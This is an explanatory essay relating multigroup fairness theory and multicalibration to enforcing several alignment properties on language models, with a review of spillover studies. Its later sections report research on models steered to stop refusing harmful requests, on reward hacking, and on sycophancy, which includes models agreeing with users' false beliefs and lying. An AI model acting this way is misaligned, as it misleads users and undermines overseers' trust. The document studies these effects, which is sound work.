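# Multigroup Fairness Methods and the Problem of Enforcing Many Alignment Properties at Once

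## What do multigroup fairness and the alignment of language models have in common?

Multigroup fairness is a branch of machine learning theory that studies how to make a single model satisfy a fairness condition on thousands of overlapping groups. Alignment is the effort to make a language model behave as people want, which means answering honestly, giving no help with serious harm, treating users evenly, and rarely refusing harmless requests. The two subjects developed separately. Fairness theory mostly concerns systems that predict something about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, while a language model writes text. But in both, a developer has to make one model meet many conditions, and a change that helps meet one condition can violate another.

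### Groups, and how a short list of them fails

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x, for example everything a bank knows about an applicant, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that an outcome y will equal 1 (the applicant repays). A classifier h returns only 1 (yes) or 0 (no). A group is a set of inputs defined by a function g, where g(x) = 1 for members and g(x) = 0 for everybody else. Groups may overlap. For example, a 30-year-old black woman belongs to "women", "black people" and "black women under forty", each of which has its own function g.

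Statistical fairness conditions compare a rate across groups. Statistical parity requires a classifier's acceptance rate, the share of people it classifies as positive, to be the same in every group. Other conditions compare false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share classified as positive among people whose true outcome is 0. For a system that flags likely offenders, it is the share flagged among people who would not have offended.

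Researchers typically applied such conditions to a few groups fixed in advance, such as races or sexes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, gave a small example of what can go wrong. Suppose half of a population is black and half white, half of each race is male, and a classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women. Its acceptance rates are then:

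| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An inspector who compares acceptance rates by race finds 50% for each race, and one who compares them by sex finds 50% for each sex, even though black women are never accepted. The same thing can happen with false positives. If the true outcome is a coin flip unrelated to race or sex, the false positive rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for black men and zero for black women.

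Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor a party. It can happen without anyone intending it, and they found similar violations after running standard learning methods on real data. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) cites the Gender Shades study of three commercial face recognition systems. All three identified gender with roughly 90% accuracy on a popular benchmark, but their accuracy differed by as much as 34% between dark-skinned women and light-skinned men.

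The obvious repair is to list more groups, and the list grows fast (ten yes-or-no attributes already give 1,024 combinations). But the list can't include every possible group, because if people may define groups after the fact, any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group it got wrong. So Kearns and colleagues require fairness on every group in a very large but structured class G, such as all the groups that a conjunction of attributes can describe.

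### Conditions for very many groups

For each group g in the class, let α(g) be the group's share of the population, and let β(g) be the gap between the classifier's acceptance rate overall and its acceptance rate inside the group:

α(g) = Pr[g(x) = 1]

β(g) = |Pr[h(x) = 1] − Pr[h(x) = 1 | g(x) = 1]|

The classifier satisfies rich-subgroup fairness at level γ if

α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ for every g in G.

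For false positive rates, α(g) becomes Pr[g(x) = 1 and y = 0], and both rates in β(g) count only people with y = 0.

In the example, men make up half the population and face no gap, so their product is zero. Black women make up a quarter and face a gap of one half, so their product is 1/8, and the classifier fails for any γ below 1/8. Multiplying by size means that a classifier can pass even if it treats a small group very differently. A group that makes up 1% of that population and never receives a positive classification contributes only 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.005, which passes at γ = 0.01. The rule weights by size because a sample of ordinary size can't support a reliable estimate for a tiny group, so nobody could check the rule without the weighting.

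Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, started from a different idea of fairness: they compared predictions with the truth. The mildest version requires only that predictions be right on average within every group. This is multiaccuracy, and in symbols close to those of Kim and colleagues it reads

|E[g(x) · (f(x) − y)]| ≤ ε for every g in G,

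where E is the average over the population and ε is a small tolerance.

Accuracy on average is a weak requirement. If every member of a group has a true probability of 1/2, a predictor that gives half of them a 1 and the other half a 0 is right on average, but it treats identical people differently. Calibration rules this out because it requires the average outcome among people who receive the prediction v to be v. For example, about 70% of the applicants whom a bank rates at 0.7 should repay. But a predictor can be calibrated on a group and still fail on its subgroups. If half of a group is certain to repay and the other half is certain not to, a predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone is calibrated on the group but wrong about every member.

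Multicalibration therefore requires calibration within every group of a large class at once, including those two halves if the class can pick them out. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) has a compact form of the condition, which for a predictor without randomness comes to

Σᵥ |E[g(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (v − y)]| ≤ ε for every g in G.

The sum runs over the values v that the predictor can output, and 1{f(x) = v} equals 1 for the people who receive v and 0 for the rest. Without the split by v, the condition reduces to multiaccuracy. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) studies a condition of intermediate strength, which requires multiaccuracy on all the groups and calibration on the whole population.

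These formulas are closely related. The product α(g) · β(g) equals |E[g(x) · (h(x) − r)]|, where r is the overall acceptance rate, so parity also bounds an average error that counts only the members of g. But parity compares a group with the overall rate, while multicalibration compares predictions with outcomes. This difference matters because the true probabilities are multicalibrated on every collection of groups, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out. Multicalibration requirements therefore cannot contradict one another, however many groups are added, since the true probabilities satisfy them all. Parity requirements can also always be satisfied together, but the only guaranteed solution is the trivial one of giving everyone the same answer.

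Both lines of work began in 2017, independently, and both teams supplied algorithms along with their definitions.

### Policies and judges

A language model takes a prompt x and samples a response z from a distribution π(z | x). The model's policy is the rule π that assigns such a distribution to every prompt.

Developers shape the policy partly through preference training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe. Developers train a model to follow instructions, then collect human judgements about which responses are better and fit a reward model to them, that is, a function R(x, z) that scores responses. Finally they adjust the language model so that the responses it samples score higher. (This is now one component of a longer process, which also includes training on tasks with checkable answers.) A penalty keeps the policy close to its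 starting point π₀. For an idealised policy that can take any form at all, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the exact result:

π(z | x) = π₀(z | x) · exp(R(x, z) / τ) / Z(x)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Preference training moves probability towards the responses that score well, among those the model might already have given. Any other traits those high-scoring responses share also become more likely.

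A behavioural property is a feature of a model's responses, such as harmfulness or needless refusal, measured as the average of a score s(x, z) over prompts. The score comes from a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and depends on how strict that judge is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. The grading, which Anthropic had deliberately made conservative, flagged many such responses for their procedural detail even when they discouraged drug use, so a laxer judge would have given the same model a better score.

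### A grid of properties and groups

Alignment researchers already write such properties as constraints. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual set-up: maximise helpfulness subject to limits on, for instance, toxicity, deception or privacy violations. Li and colleagues allow any number of these constraints, each with its own threshold. If a high score is bad, each of the k properties must satisfy

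E[sⱼ(x, z)] ≤ bⱼ for j = 1, …, k,

where x ranges over all prompts and z over the policy's responses. In the language of fairness theory, this is a problem with several properties and a single group, namely everything.

Adding groups is easy on paper. A group is now a set of prompts, such as those in Hindi, those about medication, or those in Hindi about medication, and the requirement becomes

E[sⱼ(x, z) | g(x) = 1] ≤ bⱼ for every property j and every g in G.

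The result is a grid of k properties by |G| groups, with one constraint in each of its k · |G| cells. As in multigroup fairness, we can weight the constraints by group size by requiring E[g(x) · (sⱼ(x, z) − bⱼ)] ≤ γ, which tolerates a larger excess in a rarer group. This may be a bigger problem for a language model than for a bank, since requests for help with a weapon are rare and are the ones a developer cares about.

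Anthropic tests on a grid of this kind. It sent harmful and benign requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages, which makes 112 combinations and 224 cells for the two properties. The headline figures are averages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions an application places before a conversation), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of that gap came from one policy area, illegal substances. If the 16 areas carried equal weight, even half the gap would require a drop of more than 13 percentage points in that area, which would lower the average by less than one point.

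Spillover is a change, good or bad, in a group or property that an intervention did not target. Anthropic's figures show a mild case between properties. The system prompt of its consumer chat service raised Fable 5.1's harmless rate from 94.67% to 99.53%, and refusals of benign requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Both rates rose in all four models tested with and without the prompt. The effect is small, and a system prompt contains more than safety instructions, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. The formula for the idealised policy still gives a reason to expect spillover of this kind. With several properties, R is a weighted sum of scores. Raising the weight on one score raises the average of another if the two tend to rise together among the responses to a prompt, and lowers it if one tends to fall as the other rises. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning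 from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict in practice.

Along the group axis, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Take two prompts and a harm score for which anything above zero is unsafe. If the model's responses score −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one of the two responses is unsafe. Making the safe response more cautious leaves room for the unsafe one to become more harmful. This is the same problem as in the race-and-sex example, with prompts in place of people. In one experiment, the team began with a model whose average was already within the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training against the average did not make the model any safer, while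 penalizing each unsafe response reduced their number. Training on one prompt can also affect another because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update meant for one topic can change the replies on another.

Peng's team would like every response to be safe, but they call the search for such a model "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing safety on each response makes optimisation brittle, though it also criticises the usual methods for guaranteeing their constraints only on average. Fairness researchers once faced the same two extremes, protecting a few coarse groups or each individual separately, and found a middle ground in rich classes of groups. Alignment training has so far made little use of this approach. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) puts group constraints on the reward model,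 but its demographic groups partition the data and so never overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses overlapping groups, such as prompt topics, but it applies them to a separate predictor that estimates, for example, whether a response contains a hallucination, and it does not change the policy.

Fairness methods need extending before they can be applied to alignment, because they were designed to enforce one statistic across a very large set of groups G. Work on several statistics at once is recent, and it addresses an easier problem than controlling behaviour. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends multicalibration to k related features of one outcome distribution, such as its mean, variance and skewness. The true distribution has all of those features together,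 so it provides a reference point. Honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness have no such reference point, and we can't assume in advance that any policy stays within all their limits.

Even the target of training is unsettled. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), leaves open whether training should aim at average preferences, the preferences of subgroups, compromises between them, or explicitly fairness-constrained objectives. If a developer does choose the full grid, how often does correcting one property make another worse, and by how much? The fairness algorithms correct errors on thousands of overlapping groups and provably terminate, but does the reason they terminate still apply when the constraints concern different properties? Does adding a property require as little extra data as adding a group? When do the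 limits contradict one another, and how can anyone find the violated cells in a grid too large to list? And how useful is a guarantee about predicting outcomes for a system that writes the text on which the judge will score it?

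## Does correcting one property of a language model make others worse?

Correcting one property of a language model sometimes makes others worse. A theorem gives conditions under which this must happen, and experiments on language models have found harmful side effects on other properties, helpful ones, and many that are too small to matter. In some of the best-known results, though, part of the apparent trade-off comes from interventions that damaged the model or never worked.

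### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. A developer is in this position if the training reward measures helpfulness and leaves out truthfulness. The model makes four assumptions:

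- The person's utility U(s) is continuous and goes up whenever any attribute goes up.
- Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C is continuous and also goes up with every attribute, so all the attributes draw on one budget.
- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it can't fall.
- The machine's objective goes up with each of the J attributes it includes and ignores the rest, and the machine pushes this objective as high as it will go.

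It follows that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed budget on an attribute that counts, and score higher, so that state would not be final.

The paper's own illustration is a content recommender with four attributes. A version with two attributes, renamed to suit a language model, shows the same thing. Let utility be h + t, where h is helpfulness and t is truthfulness, let neither fall below zero, and let the budget be h² + t² ≤ 100. The developer rewards only h. Training then moves the model down this table:

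| Helpfulness h | Truthfulness t | Utility h + t |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The model starts out truthful and not very helpful. At first the total rises along with helpfulness, because raising helpfulness uses little of the budget when helpfulness is low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it yields per unit of budget, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). Here sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ), which at the start is 0.18 for helpfulness and 0.05 for truthfulness. The two sensitivities are equal when both attributes reach 7.07. Beyond that point each step reduces truthfulness more than it increases helpfulness, but training continues because the objective contains only h.

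The damage in this example stops at a total of 10 because truthfulness can't drop below zero. The main theorem concerns how far utility can fall when the floor is lower. It assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states at least as good as u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. (Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u.) Under this assumption, optimising any objective that omits an attribute ends at or below u, however low u is, as long as the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this result fails for some incomplete objectives.

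A linear budget is one exception. If utility is helpfulness plus truthfulness, h + t, and the budget is h + t ≤ 10, a model at the limit loses exactly one point of truthfulness for each point of helpfulness it gains, so the total stays at 10.

A model with unused budget is probably a more relevant exception. If the original example starts at h = 1 and t = 1, for a total of 2, training on helpfulness alone still drives truthfulness to zero, but the total rises to 10, so the person is better off. If training also has to keep truthfulness at 1, helpfulness can reach 9.95 and the total 10.95. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that holding every omitted attribute fixed removes the problem in general, provided the objective gives the remaining attributes the same weights the person would. They add that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown, which is the usual situation.

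The person can also revise the objective as the machine runs. At each check, they reward the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, then let the machine take a small step before the next check. In the example, this means rewarding helpfulness up to 7.07 and then stopping. The guarantee requires a machine that doesn't waste resources, meaning one that lowers an omitted attribute only when this brings some gain. If the machine may give up a lot of truthfulness for a tiny gain in helpfulness, no running time is safe, and the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately. If the person both revises the objective and holds the other attributes fixed at each step, the process converges to the best possible state, given a concave utility and a convex budget.

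NeurIPS (2020), in its meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, recorded a concern about whether the results apply to real settings. For language models, the most doubtful assumption is the shared budget. A reply to most prompts can be helpful, truthful and harmless all at once, so it's unclear what these properties are competing for. Training also stops well short of the limit, and the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point restricts optimization further. The theorem is therefore relevant to optimizing a few properties very hard in a model that can no longer improve one property without giving up another. It can't be used to estimate what a moderate correction does to today's models. Spillover can also happen without a shared budget, since two traits may tend to occur in the same responses.

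### Displacement, damage or noise

Suppose a developer reduces a model's gender bias and finds that its measured religious bias has gone up. The intervention may have caused a trade-off specific to those two properties, which is the kind the theorem describes. It may instead have damaged the model generally, making its grammar, arithmetic and everything else worse too. Or the model's religious bias may not have changed, and the score may have risen by chance because the test set was small.

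A displaced violation calls for a constraint on religious bias, a damaged model calls for a gentler intervention, and noise calls for more test questions. Evidence for displacement must show that the target improved, that unrelated abilities held up, and that the change elsewhere is larger than sampling error. A control, such as the same amount of training towards a different goal, also helps a great deal.

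### Removing one kind of bias

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested ten open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters on StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. Each item has a context sentence, such as "My neighbor is Hispanic", and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite, and an irrelevant remark. The coherence score is the percentage of items on which the model gives at least one of the two meaningful continuations a higher probability than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score is the percentage on which it finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score multiplies them:

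combined = coherence × min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype) / 50

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72.

The team used four techniques. Two of them, logit steering and activation patching, find the direction in the model's internal activations that separates, for instance, "He is" from "She is", and subtract it while the model runs. Logit steering does this at one layer and activation patching at the last five. The third technique, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights, and the fourth is a prompt that asks for unbiased answers. The team applied each technique to ten models, targeting each of four kinds of bias separately, for a total of 160 interventions. They scored every intervention on all four kinds of bias, which gave 160 on-target and 480 off-target evaluations.

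The combined score improved significantly on the target in only 33 of the 160 cases (20.6%) and worsened significantly in about 151 of the 480 off-target evaluations (31.5%). Chand and colleagues interpret this as evidence that concepts such as race and religion overlap inside the model, so that adjusting one necessarily disturbs the others.

General damage to the models explains much of it at least as well. Interventions against profession bias lowered the combined score for profession by 3.16 points on average, and those against racial bias lowered the score for race by 1.70. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, with the smaller models generally losing more. Most of the techniques also hardly worked. Logit steering lowered the stereotype score on its own target in 35% of runs, activation patching in 42.5% and the prompt in 45%, while a random change to the model would lower it about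 half the time. BiasEdit did better, at 72.5%. An intervention that doesn't correct its target doesn't provide much evidence about the side effects of correction. The plot of individual runs includes a dense cluster where the targeted stereotype score fell and another rose, so displacement may well have occurred in some of them, but the headline percentages mix those runs with the failures.

Noise is a smaller worry overall but a serious one for religion. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 24 significant changes in either direction among 480 comparisons, so it can't account for 151 harmful ones. But the religion test has only 78 items, compared with 242 for gender and 976 for race. At a coherence score of 90, a single changed answer about religion can move the combined score by 2.3 points. Religion showed both the largest harmful spillovers and the largest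 helpful ones, which is to be expected from a small test set, as Chand and colleagues point out.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used an intervention that did work. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The pairs came from 3,847 questions about gender in BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias. They then tested the models on held-out gender questions and on the benchmark's other attributes, including age, race, religion, disability and physical appearance.

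Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous. For example, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the question is which teacher is good. The right answer is that there is no way to know. The unambiguous version adds that the female teacher has many bad reviews and the male teacher has more experience, so the right answer is the man.

Aggregate accuracy rose on every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 percentage points in Mistral 7B, 7.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This is a large beneficial spillover, since the training questions were all about gender. But the results for physical appearance look different once the ambiguous and clear questions are separated:

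| Change in accuracy on physical appearance (points) | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability, but gained 11.6 on those about race. Paraschou and colleagues compare the pattern to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when the data are split up. Here the trend reverses in only one half of the data, and the average hides that reversal, much as in fairness gerrymandering.

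The pattern may mean that the models became less willing to withhold an answer, except on gender, where the training pairs explicitly taught them when to do so. "Unknown" is always the right answer to ambiguous questions and never to clear ones, so a model that names somebody more often will gain on the clear questions and lose on the ambiguous ones, whatever stereotypes it absorbed in its original training. Accuracy also doesn't record whether the wrong picks followed the stereotype, so the models may not have become more prejudiced about looks.

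Noise can't explain the fall in Mistral's and Llama's scores, since Llama's drop is equivalent to 113 of the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance. Qwen's drop is equivalent to only 19 questions, and the table of its ambiguous results contains an impossible p-value of 1.611, so its significance tests deserve less trust. Before the training, Mistral often failed to answer in the required format, and its accuracy figures leave those failures out. Counting them as wrong answers shrinks its drop from 11.0 points to about 7.6, which is still substantial. General damage looks unlikely given the gains on clear questions, though the team didn't test any ability outside BBQ. The team also didn't train a control model on another category of questions, such as age, so the experiment can't separate the effect of gender training from the effect of practising BBQ questions.

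Even so, the results are milder than those for ordinary classifiers. Paraschou and colleagues cite Chen, Zhang and others (2024), who found that improving fairness on one attribute reduced it on untargeted attributes in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in as many as 88.3%.

### Steering one behaviour and measuring the rest

Alignment properties differ from one another more than biases on different attributes do, and *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of them. Steering means changing a model's internal activations while it runs, usually by adding or removing a direction that researchers have linked to some behaviour. *SteeringSafety* applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The aims were to reduce hallucination, to reduce bias, and to suppress refusal so that the model complies with harmful requests. The study then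 measured the effects on the other properties, using 18 datasets.

Entanglement, their measure of spillover, is the root mean square of the changes on datasets outside the target. The table gives it in percentage points, averaged over models. "Social behaviours" are sycophancy (flattering agreement), favouring the developer's brand, posing as human-like, and trying to keep the user talking. "Normative judgement" means everyday moral questions, and "epistemic integrity" means avoiding popular misconceptions and not distorting a user's text.

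| Measured behaviour | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | (target) | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | (target) |
| Refusal | (target) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The largest average side effects are in the refusal column, but suppressing refusal is an attack on the model rather than a correction. When Siu and colleagues tried to improve a property, the average side effects were mostly between 1 and 4 points, except for normative judgement at 6.9. These averages hide some large individual effects, with social behaviours getting worse by as much as 76%. They also include ineffective methods. Three of the five hardly changed refusal, so an effective jailbreak probably has larger side effects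 than the refusal average.

A root mean square counts improvements as well as harms, so Siu and colleagues sorted 990 off-target changes by sign, leaving out political views. They found 515 harmful changes, 343 beneficial ones and 132 that were exactly zero. The harmful changes were larger and made up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes. But in one case, when the team suppressed refusal, most of the change in epistemic integrity was an improvement.

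This experiment controls well for general damage to the model. Reasoning performance barely changed, and before testing, the team discarded any steering direction that changed the model's output too much on harmless instructions. When they dropped this filter, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination, which suggests that crude interventions cause a good deal of the reported spillover. However, the reasoning tests required only a one-token answer, so they might miss a loss of quality in longer replies.

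Noise is harder to rule out. Each of the four social behaviours has only 109 or 110 test prompts, so a shift of 3.7 points amounts to about four changed verdicts. The judge was GPT-4o, whose agreement with human annotators on this benchmark averages 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Siu and colleagues advise treating these results as trends. A shift of 12.9 points, or 14 verdicts, that recurs across models is more convincing. Harmful changes also outnumbered beneficial ones, which suggests a real effect, although the 990 changes share models and prompts, so they aren't independent, and some scores started so high that they had little room to rise.

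The side effects of steering can also differ between models, which makes them harder to predict. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another, so developers would have to measure a correction's side effects on each model. Steering improved Llama 3.1 8B's moral judgement by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods used increased its bias.

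Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt resembles the target cases. For refusal, it kept the full effect and brought the side effects back to about the level of filtered steering. Conditional steering is a rough version of holding the omitted attributes fixed, as in the theorem. The method failed for bias because the prompts in the bias tests look too much like ordinary ones, so the condition was met too often.

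### Training for warmth

Siu and colleagues cite *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) for the finding that preference training can reduce truthfulness. But preference training changes many things about a model at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the loss.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models for a single trait, warmth. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote each model reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. Warmth isn't a safety property, but developers want it, and none of the training data was meant to make the models less accurate.

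The warm models were less accurate than the originals. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.2 on prompts about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. When the question included a false belief of the user's, such as a wrong guess at the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap on ordinary questions widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (University of Oxford, 2026) announced the study's publication in *Nature*.

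Of these experiments, this one has the best controls. The warm models refused harmful requests at about the same rate as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. This is evidence against general damage in the four larger models. Warm replies were shorter, but the effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. The most useful control was fine-tuning Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below, so the warmth caused the effect, not fine-tuning itself. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

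Noise is an unlikely explanation, given the sample sizes (500 questions for three of the tests and 125 for the conspiracy prompts) and the agreement across five models. The pattern is displacement, or something very close to it, because the models gained warmth and lost accuracy while their other measured abilities mostly stayed the same. A developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would have missed the loss of accuracy.

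### Small, null and helpful spillovers

Several 2026 experiments made one alignment property worse, and the others mostly did not get worse with it, as they should have if the properties were tightly linked. The clearest case is *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026).

Fine-tuning models of 20 to 235 billion parameters on sycophantic answers made them somewhat better at recognising when they were being tested, but raised other kinds of misalignment, such as lying on factual questions, by less than 5 percentage points.

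*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests a harsher intervention, reinforcement learning that rewards misbehaviour. One version rewarded complying with requests a model would normally refuse, and another rewarded exploiting flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking). After the training against refusal, every model took harmful actions more often in a test of autonomous agents. The increase was slight after the reward-hacking training. Severe misalignment on unrelated topics stayed near zero, and general abilities dipped only a little. Lying increased in one model after the reward-hacking training, but it also increased after training on ordinary bug fixes with no deliberately planted loopholes, so at least some of that spillover may come from further training of any kind. Both experiments made a property worse on purpose, and improving a property need not have the opposite effects.

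*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training methods, which teach a model to give consistent answers, reliably suppressed reward hacking but amplified sycophancy. The proposed reason is that consistency training reinforces agreeing with the user because it is a single coherent habit, whereas reward hacking consists of many narrow tricks. Measurements of how much the behaviour varies fit this explanation, with about ten times more divergence for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophancy increased most in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and the increase almost vanished in models that had such training.

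Some spillovers come from the training data rather than from a trade-off between properties. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), models learned sycophancy from preference data unrelated to it, because the teacher models that supplied the responses were sycophantic. A developer could remove this spillover by choosing a different teacher, without giving up anything else.

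### Whether the effects persist in larger models

Most of the models in these experiments are small. Chand's, Paraschou's and Siu's teams used no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and even GPT-4o, the strongest model in the warmth study, is much less capable than the models of late 2026. There is little evidence about current frontier models. Anthropic's comparison of Claude with and without a system prompt suggests a small effect, but it covers only one pair of properties.

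General damage is probably smaller in larger models. Chand and colleagues found the larger losses of coherence mostly in their smaller models, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' study of warmth training, only the smallest model lost general knowledge. Displacement may decrease less with size. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns of entanglement in Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised error rates in every model they tested, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o.

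## How does multicalibration correct errors on thousands of overlapping groups, and why does the process end?

Multicalibration algorithms correct one error at a time. They find a group and a prediction level where the predictions are wrong on average, shift those predictions by the average error, and search again. A correction can make the predictions worse for another group, but it always lowers the squared error over the whole population. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. Fine-tuning a language model to correct one behaviour after another has no such guarantee.

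### The algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start with a predictor that gives everyone 1/2. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bands, for example ten bands of width 0.1. Each group then splits into slices, where a slice is the set of members whose current predictions fall in the same band. The algorithm goes through the slices as follows:

1. Pick a group and a band, and skip the slice if it is too small to measure reliably.
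2. Compare the average prediction in the slice with the average outcome, estimated from people whose outcomes are known.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the prediction of everyone in the slice, cutting off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Stop when a full pass through all the groups and bands finds nothing to correct.

For example, suppose a bank predicts a repayment probability of about 0.6 for some women under forty, and 80% of those women repay their loans. The algorithm adds 0.2 to each of their predictions and leaves everyone else's unchanged. At the end, it gives everyone in a band that band's average prediction.

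When the algorithm stops, the predictor is multicalibrated up to the tolerance, because the stopping test is the definition of multicalibration (with an exception for very small slices). The finished predictor consists of the starting value and a list of corrections to apply in order. The number of corrections may be far smaller than the number of groups.

### Why it stops

Let a slice contain a share p of the population, and let Δ be the average of y − f(x) within it. Adding Δ to a member's prediction changes the squared error for that person from (y − f)² to

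(y − f − Δ)² = (y − f)² − 2Δ(y − f) + Δ².

Since y − f averages Δ over the slice, the average squared error there changes by −2Δ² + Δ² = −Δ². Predictions outside the slice stay the same, so the average squared error over the whole population falls by pΔ². Cutting off predictions at 0 or 1 can only lower it further, because every outcome is 0 or 1.

Correcting a slice with 10% of the population and an average error of 0.2 lowers the squared error by 0.1 · 0.2² = 0.004. Squared error is always between 0 and 1, so at most 1/0.004 = 250 corrections of this size are possible. If the predictor starts at 1/2, its initial squared error is exactly 0.25 whatever the outcomes are, so at most 62 are possible.

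In practice the algorithm has only an estimate of Δ. If the estimate is off by e, the same algebra shows that the squared error drops by p(Δ² − e²), so it still falls as long as e is smaller in size than Δ. If the estimate is 0.15 when Δ is 0.2, the drop is 0.00375.

Adding a thousand groups makes each search longer, but it doesn't raise the limit on corrections, which depends on the size of the smallest correction. For a tolerance α, bands of width λ and groups that each make up at least a share γ of the population, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a limit proportional to 1/(α³λγ). With α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the constants in their proof give a limit of 3.2 million corrections. That is a worst case, in which every correction applies to the smallest permitted slice and the smallest error worth correcting.

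The argument also works if a developer starts with an existing predictor instead of 1/2. Since corrections only lower the squared error, multicalibration hardly reduces accuracy.

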